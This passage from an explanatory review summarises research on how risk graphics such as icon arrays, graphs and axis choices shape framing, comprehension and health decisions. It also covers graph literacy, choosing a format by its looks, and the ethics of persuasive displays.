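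This evidence bears only indirectly on framing, because the studies mostly measured whether people understood a chance better or wanted to act on it, not whether animation narrowed the gap between responses to two frames. Static graphics also have a practical advantage because people can print them and use them without a good internet connection.

### Turning icon arrays into numbers

Another way to make people process a chart more deeply is to have them write down what it shows. Tiede and Gaissmaier (2023), in *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?*, asked 665 US adults to imagine having multiple sclerosis and choose one of six invented drugs. Participants saw how many people in 100 would benefit from each drug and how many would have side effects. Two drugs were correct choices, because each was at least as good as two others on both measures and better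 on at least one.

Some participants saw only numbers, some saw only icon arrays, and some saw numbers for three drugs and icon arrays for the other three. The mixture led to the worst decisions. Without time pressure, the odds of a correct choice were about five times higher with numbers throughout than with the mixture, and about four times higher with icon arrays throughout. A patient could easily face such a mixture when comparing a hospital leaflet with a website.

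Another group saw the mixed formats but had to type the figures from the icon arrays into boxes before choosing. They copied about 91% of the figures correctly. Their odds of choosing well were nearly six times those of people who saw the mixed formats without this step, and they did about as well as the groups with a consistent format. Their answers to factual questions about the drugs did not improve.

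Something other than the typing may have helped participants. Their entries stayed on the screen, so they could compare all six drugs numerically, and they had also spent extra time with the information. A designer could provide the same comparison by printing numbers beside every array, and the researchers did not test whether typing adds anything to that. More numerate people benefited most, which the researchers had not expected.

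The mixed format also introduced a bias. People were more likely to choose a drug shown as an icon array, with an estimated probability of 64.9% (95% interval roughly 52% to 76%), where 50% would mean no preference. Because of how the researchers coded their analysis, this estimate strictly describes people who had chosen one of the inferior drugs. It still suggests that charting one option and describing another in text can influence a choice.

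Icon arrays had no general advantage here. People took longer with them than with numbers and answered slightly fewer factual questions correctly, and a time limit widened the gap. This may be partly because participants had to compare 12 arrays at once, whereas most earlier experiments showed only one.

### Numeracy and graph literacy

People's skill with numbers and with graphs affects both how much a frame sways them and how much a chart helps them. More numerate people are often better at resisting framing in numbers, but apparently not in graphs. In the surgery experiment, charts showing both outcomes mainly helped less numerate people.

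A chart can help only people who can read it. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues note that people with high graph literacy draw more complex information from line graphs and more of the main conclusions from bar graphs. In *The Lure of Beauty*, Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) gave 160 students in Spain information on the benefits and side effects of three painkillers, either as numbers or as graphs. They tested the students with the information in front of them and again from memory about two hours later. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

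| Students | Numbers | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower graph literacy | 76.2 | 66.7 |
| Higher graph literacy | 70.3 | 77.4 |

Students with lower graph literacy did better with numbers than with graphs (p < 0.001). Students with higher graph literacy did better with graphs, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for numeracy (p = 0.18). Half of the students had chosen their own format, so the table mixes random assignment with free choice. However, an earlier experiment by Gaissmaier and colleagues found the same pattern.

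Skill can also make some biases worse, such as the within-the-bar bias that Okan and colleagues studied and the tendency to favour changes that cross a colour boundary in a risk matrix. The design of an axis or colour scale can mislead readers in these ways only if they use it.

Claims that graph literacy doesn't matter call for caution, because researchers often measure it with only four questions. In the multiple sclerosis experiment, people's answers to these questions were barely consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.33, and a consistent test scores near 1). Such a rough measure can hide a real relationship. Wijnker and colleagues used the same test when they found that graph literacy did not protect people from misleading charts.

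### Choosing a format by its looks

If different people understand different formats best, letting them choose could help. In the painkiller experiment, Gaissmaier and colleagues let half of the students choose a format after showing them a short example of each. Of these 80 students, 50 picked graphs. Those who picked graphs had almost the same graph literacy and numeracy as those who picked numbers, so the students did not choose the format that suited their skills.

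Having a choice did not improve people's overall knowledge. The average score was 71.7% with a choice and 70.8% without one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, so a small benefit remains possible. People who chose did slightly better on questions about exact figures.

Students rated graphs as more attractive than numbers (3.77 against 3.20 on a five-point scale). They also rated a format as more attractive if they had chosen it, and Gaissmaier and colleagues conclude from this that people choose largely by appearance. But the students gave their ratings after choosing, and people often like an option more once they have chosen it, so the ratings can't show whether the attraction or the choice came first.

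The guardrail experiment gives some support to the idea that a chart's appearance matters. Many people said they liked their favourite chart for its clean layout, fewer overlapping lines or more detailed axis. Participants mostly preferred charts with lines for similar countries or companies, or for real examples at each percentile, and their preferences barely changed when the task called for a different comparison. A designer who asks users which chart they like best may therefore end up with lines for similar countries, which made estimates of COVID-19 rank worse.

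### Whether a chart persuades by being there

If charts attract people, they might also persuade them regardless of what they show. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported in 2014 that adding a trivial chart to a description of a drug made people believe more strongly that the drug worked. They suggested that people associate charts with science.

In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) proposed a simpler explanation, that the chart helped people see how effective the drug was. They ran four replications with 623 people in total, and describe a control in which people without a chart read an extra sentence repeating the two quantities, so both groups got the same information twice.

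Dragicevic and Jansen found that text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. The chart seemed to improve understanding, though probably only very slightly. They allow that the original effect may appear under particular conditions, but their results make it hard to believe that a chart generally gives a claim extra authority.

Charts may still have an advantage in other settings. The driving instructor got slightly better ratings with pie charts than with sentences, and icon arrays drew choices away from drugs described in numbers. Neither result requires people to think that charts are scientific.

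### From impressions to behaviour

Most of these remedies aim to correct people's impressions, which may have little influence on what they do. The Making Numbers Meaningful review found much stronger evidence about perceptions than about intentions or behaviour, and in the experiments on the invented disease Slibitis, the format changed protective choices less than it changed perceived risk. Those choices were also hypothetical, and real ones involve costs, habits and other people's advice.

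One experiment did follow people's behaviour. In 2011, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Edward Cokely gave 744 sexually active young adults a brochure about sexually transmitted diseases. Messages about gains did more to promote condom use, while messages about losses did more to promote screening. When the brochure included visual aids, both messages were equally effective. The visual aids apparently removed the framing effect by strengthening the weaker message, which is what a health campaign would want. But the participants reported their own behaviour, and the average effect of goal framing in other research is close to zero.

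Ivan Buljan and colleagues found in two randomised trials that framing did not affect how well people understood the plain-language summaries that accompany Cochrane reviews. This is consistent with the experiments on impressions, since a reader can correctly recall that 15% of patients had a side effect and still find that figure more alarming than "85% had none".

### Balance, purpose and persuasion

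Researchers disagree about what designers should aim for. Some think balanced displays can largely remove framing effects, so designers should use them. The best evidence for this view comes from the driving-instructor and surgery experiments, and it is encouraging but limited.

Balance is also clearest for a single percentage, because a chart can give equal weight to the percentage and the remainder. An axis range has no two such parts to balance, so the temperature chart that made a century of warming look flat was no more balanced than one in which the rise filled the full height.

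Correll and colleagues reject a sharp line between deceptive and truthful axes and think designers should choose an axis to suit their purpose. But someone who wants a trivial difference to look alarming can also claim a purpose. Stating the purpose on the chart lets readers question it, though research on warnings suggests that a note about the axis won't fully undo the impression the bars create. Designers who choose an axis this way therefore still need evidence of how large the difference is in practical terms.

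Working designers seem to take a similar approach. In *Designing Annotations in Visualization* (2026), several practitioners described writing assumptions and caveats on the chart itself when people were likely to share it or when a misreading would have serious consequences. One said that facts obvious to a chart's author may not be obvious to its readers, and "that's where we end up adding a bunch of annotations". An educator warned that no design can completely prevent deliberate misuse. The interviews did not measure whether the annotations worked.

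Others defend displays designed to persuade. Health campaigns aim to change behaviour, and if nearly everyone would benefit from a vaccine or a condom, a chart that makes the danger vivid may do more good than one that leaves people indifferent. Every display affects readers somehow, so a campaign might as well choose one that helps them.

This argument is strongest when the right action is the same for almost everyone. It is much weaker for a drug like tamoxifen, because well-informed women could reasonably disagree about whether a lower chance of cancer is worth the side effects. The argument also assumes that persuasion works, but foreground-only arrays have not been shown to improve real behaviour, and they leave people with a poorer understanding of how large the risk is.

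A chart can persuade people without leaving anything out. An array of a million dots with one red dot made people less averse to a COVID-19 vaccine by showing everyone at risk.
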